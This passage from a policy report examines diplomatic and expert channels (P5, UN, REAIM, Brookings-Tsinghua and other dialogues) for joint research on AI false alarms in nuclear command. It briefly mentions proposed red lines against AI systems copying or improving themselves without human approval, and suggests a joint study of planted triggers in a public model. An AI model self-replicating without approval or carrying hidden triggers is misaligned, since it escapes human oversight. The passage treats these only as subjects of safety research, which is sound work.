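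The P5 glossary is a useful precedent because joint AI research also needs shared definitions. The five states could agree on what human control, a false alarm and an AI incident mean in nuclear command. But any of them can block a text, and the group has never run a technical experiment. It also excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that repeated the sentence about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. In the article, AI comes up only in Trump's remarks about his separate conversation with Xi.

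A dialogue on nuclear risk among the United States, Russia and China, the three states with the largest arsenals, could reasonably include false alarms from AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three would keep coordinating at the working level. China has consistently refused three-way talks on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, and Global Times calls such talks neither fair nor realistic at this stage. Research on warning errors might avoid this objection because it wouldn't limit any state's arsenal. France and Britain have no part in the dialogue, and it could quickly lose support if relations between any two of the three leaders soured.

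### The United Nations and the REAIM summits

China told reporters in September that it would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations (UN) to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In late November, China and the Netherlands jointly backed international rules on military AI, with a role for the UN, as El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* ("China and the Netherlands agree to strengthen international cooperation to regulate the military use of AI") reports.

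All nine nuclear-armed states are UN members, but their votes on military AI show little agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later it adopted one on AI in NC3, which asked nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control. More than 110 countries voted in favour, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those that did not. Three of those four had already promised human control in 2022, so they may object to the Assembly telling them how to run their nuclear command rather than to human control itself.

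The UN also has no obvious place for the research. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI but limited it to non-military subjects. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research can study military AI and bring experts together, though it does not run a laboratory for testing warning models. Its meetings could suit states that will not attend one organised by Washington or Beijing.

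The REAIM summits let governments and companies discuss military AI more freely, but the most important rivals are only partly involved. China did not endorse the 2024 Blueprint. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, Britain and France supported the final declaration, but the United States and China did not. REAIM may therefore be a good place to publish a testing method but a poor place for those two countries to start joint work.

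### Where the other seven states stand

Most of the diplomacy in 2026 has involved Washington and Beijing. The other seven states differ both in what they have promised and in which channels they can use:

| State | Position on human control of nuclear use | Channels it could use |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Pledged it in 2022 | P5, REAIM and the network of AI safety institutes |
| France | Pledged it in 2022 | The same as the United Kingdom |
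| Russia | Has said in some form that humans will stay in control, but has not joined the 2022 pledge | P5 and the new three-power dialogue |
| India | Has said so in some form, but has not joined the 2022 pledge | UN and direct agreements with Pakistan |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the 2022 wording in 2024 | UN, REAIM and direct agreements with India |
| Israel | None stated | UN and expert dialogues |
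| North Korea | None stated | UN, with no regular technical contact |

Britain and France would be the easiest to involve, but they are American allies, so joint work with them alone would not address the main rivalries. Russia has generally argued against new rules for military AI on the grounds that existing international law is enough, but that position does not rule out research. The war in Ukraine and Russia's treatment of scientists with foreign contacts are more serious obstacles.

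India and Pakistan already have something close to an incident channel. In 2007 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident with nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive fallout or create a risk of nuclear war. They also have a hotline between senior army officers, which they used to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025.

Such arrangements can fail when they are needed. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had not been informed at once. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and this missile was conventional, but Pakistan's radar operators could not have told that from their screens. The two countries could study this problem with invented missile tracks, measuring how quickly a message must arrive to change what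 operators do.

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so its officials cannot easily discuss how AI would be used to command them. Israeli researchers could still work on civilian data. North Korea is the hardest case. A law it passed in 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. It is unclear whether officers or machines would carry out the strike, and foreign scientists are not in a position to ask.

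### What the expert dialogues have produced

Experts can discuss subjects that governments avoid, because nobody takes their words as official policy. Participants in a Track 2 dialogue hold no government office, while Track 1.5 dialogues include officials attending in a private capacity.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years. In September 2026, shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met, two participants published proposals. One of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, wrote that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or most important infrastructure.

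Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit red lines against AI independently deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries would not use the phrase for different amounts of automation. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas, according to The Straits Times.

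Jiang's definition of human control could lead to research more readily than the red lines, which are promises that have to come from governments. American and Chinese universities could help define human control by running the same tests of it with volunteers.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more scientific. Since October 2023 they have brought together prominent AI researchers from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, such as a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for funding for independent research on AI safety and on ways to verify what other countries are doing.

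The participants in these dialogues have the technical skill for joint experiments, and many could run one in their own laboratories. But the dialogues focus on the dangers of very capable AI in general. Most of the scientists have never worked with nuclear warning systems, so they would need advice from people who have.

Perry World House started a project in 2026 to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that could gain support in both the near and longer term. It will consider what Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept, and what other nuclear powers think. The timing reflects setbacks in the older channels. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House suspects that cooperation may now be easier on AI and nuclear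 weapons than in other areas of nuclear policy. It aims to develop proposals for governments and has announced no joint experiment.

SIPRI's Stockholm workshop drew people from more nuclear-armed states than any of the other channels, so it would be a sensible place to look for partners outside the United States and China.

### How expert work reaches governments

Experts influence governments mostly through personal contacts. Some participants are former officials who still know people in office, and some later return to government. Experts brief ministries after meetings and publish papers that officials can use without acknowledging the source. They can also test how the other side reacts to an idea before any minister has to defend it.

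It is hard to prove that a particular idea reached governments this way. Jiang proposed a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026, and the presidents agreed on an incident channel the same month. But Bessent was already promoting such a channel in his talks with He, so the proposal may have reflected official thinking as much as shaped it. Experts may also misjudge what governments will accept, as the optimism of the unofficial group in Kimmel's poll suggests.

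Private scientists can carry out joint projects as well as give advice, as they did during the Cold War. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor nuclear test sites. American seismologists set up instruments near Semipalatinsk that summer, two years before the governments' joint experiment there. They measured how seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which mattered to the dispute over the size of Soviet tests. Evgeny Velikhov, who arranged the project on the Soviet side, also advised Mikhail Gorbachev and could take the results directly to him. The project showed that Soviet leaders would allow foreign instruments close to a nuclear test site while diplomats were still arguing about verification.

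AI researchers could start with a smaller project, such as a joint study of planted triggers in a public model. Because of secrecy laws in China and Russia, even an unofficial project would probably need approval from someone in government. Participants in the official AI dialogue could ask for that approval now, without committing either armed force to anything.
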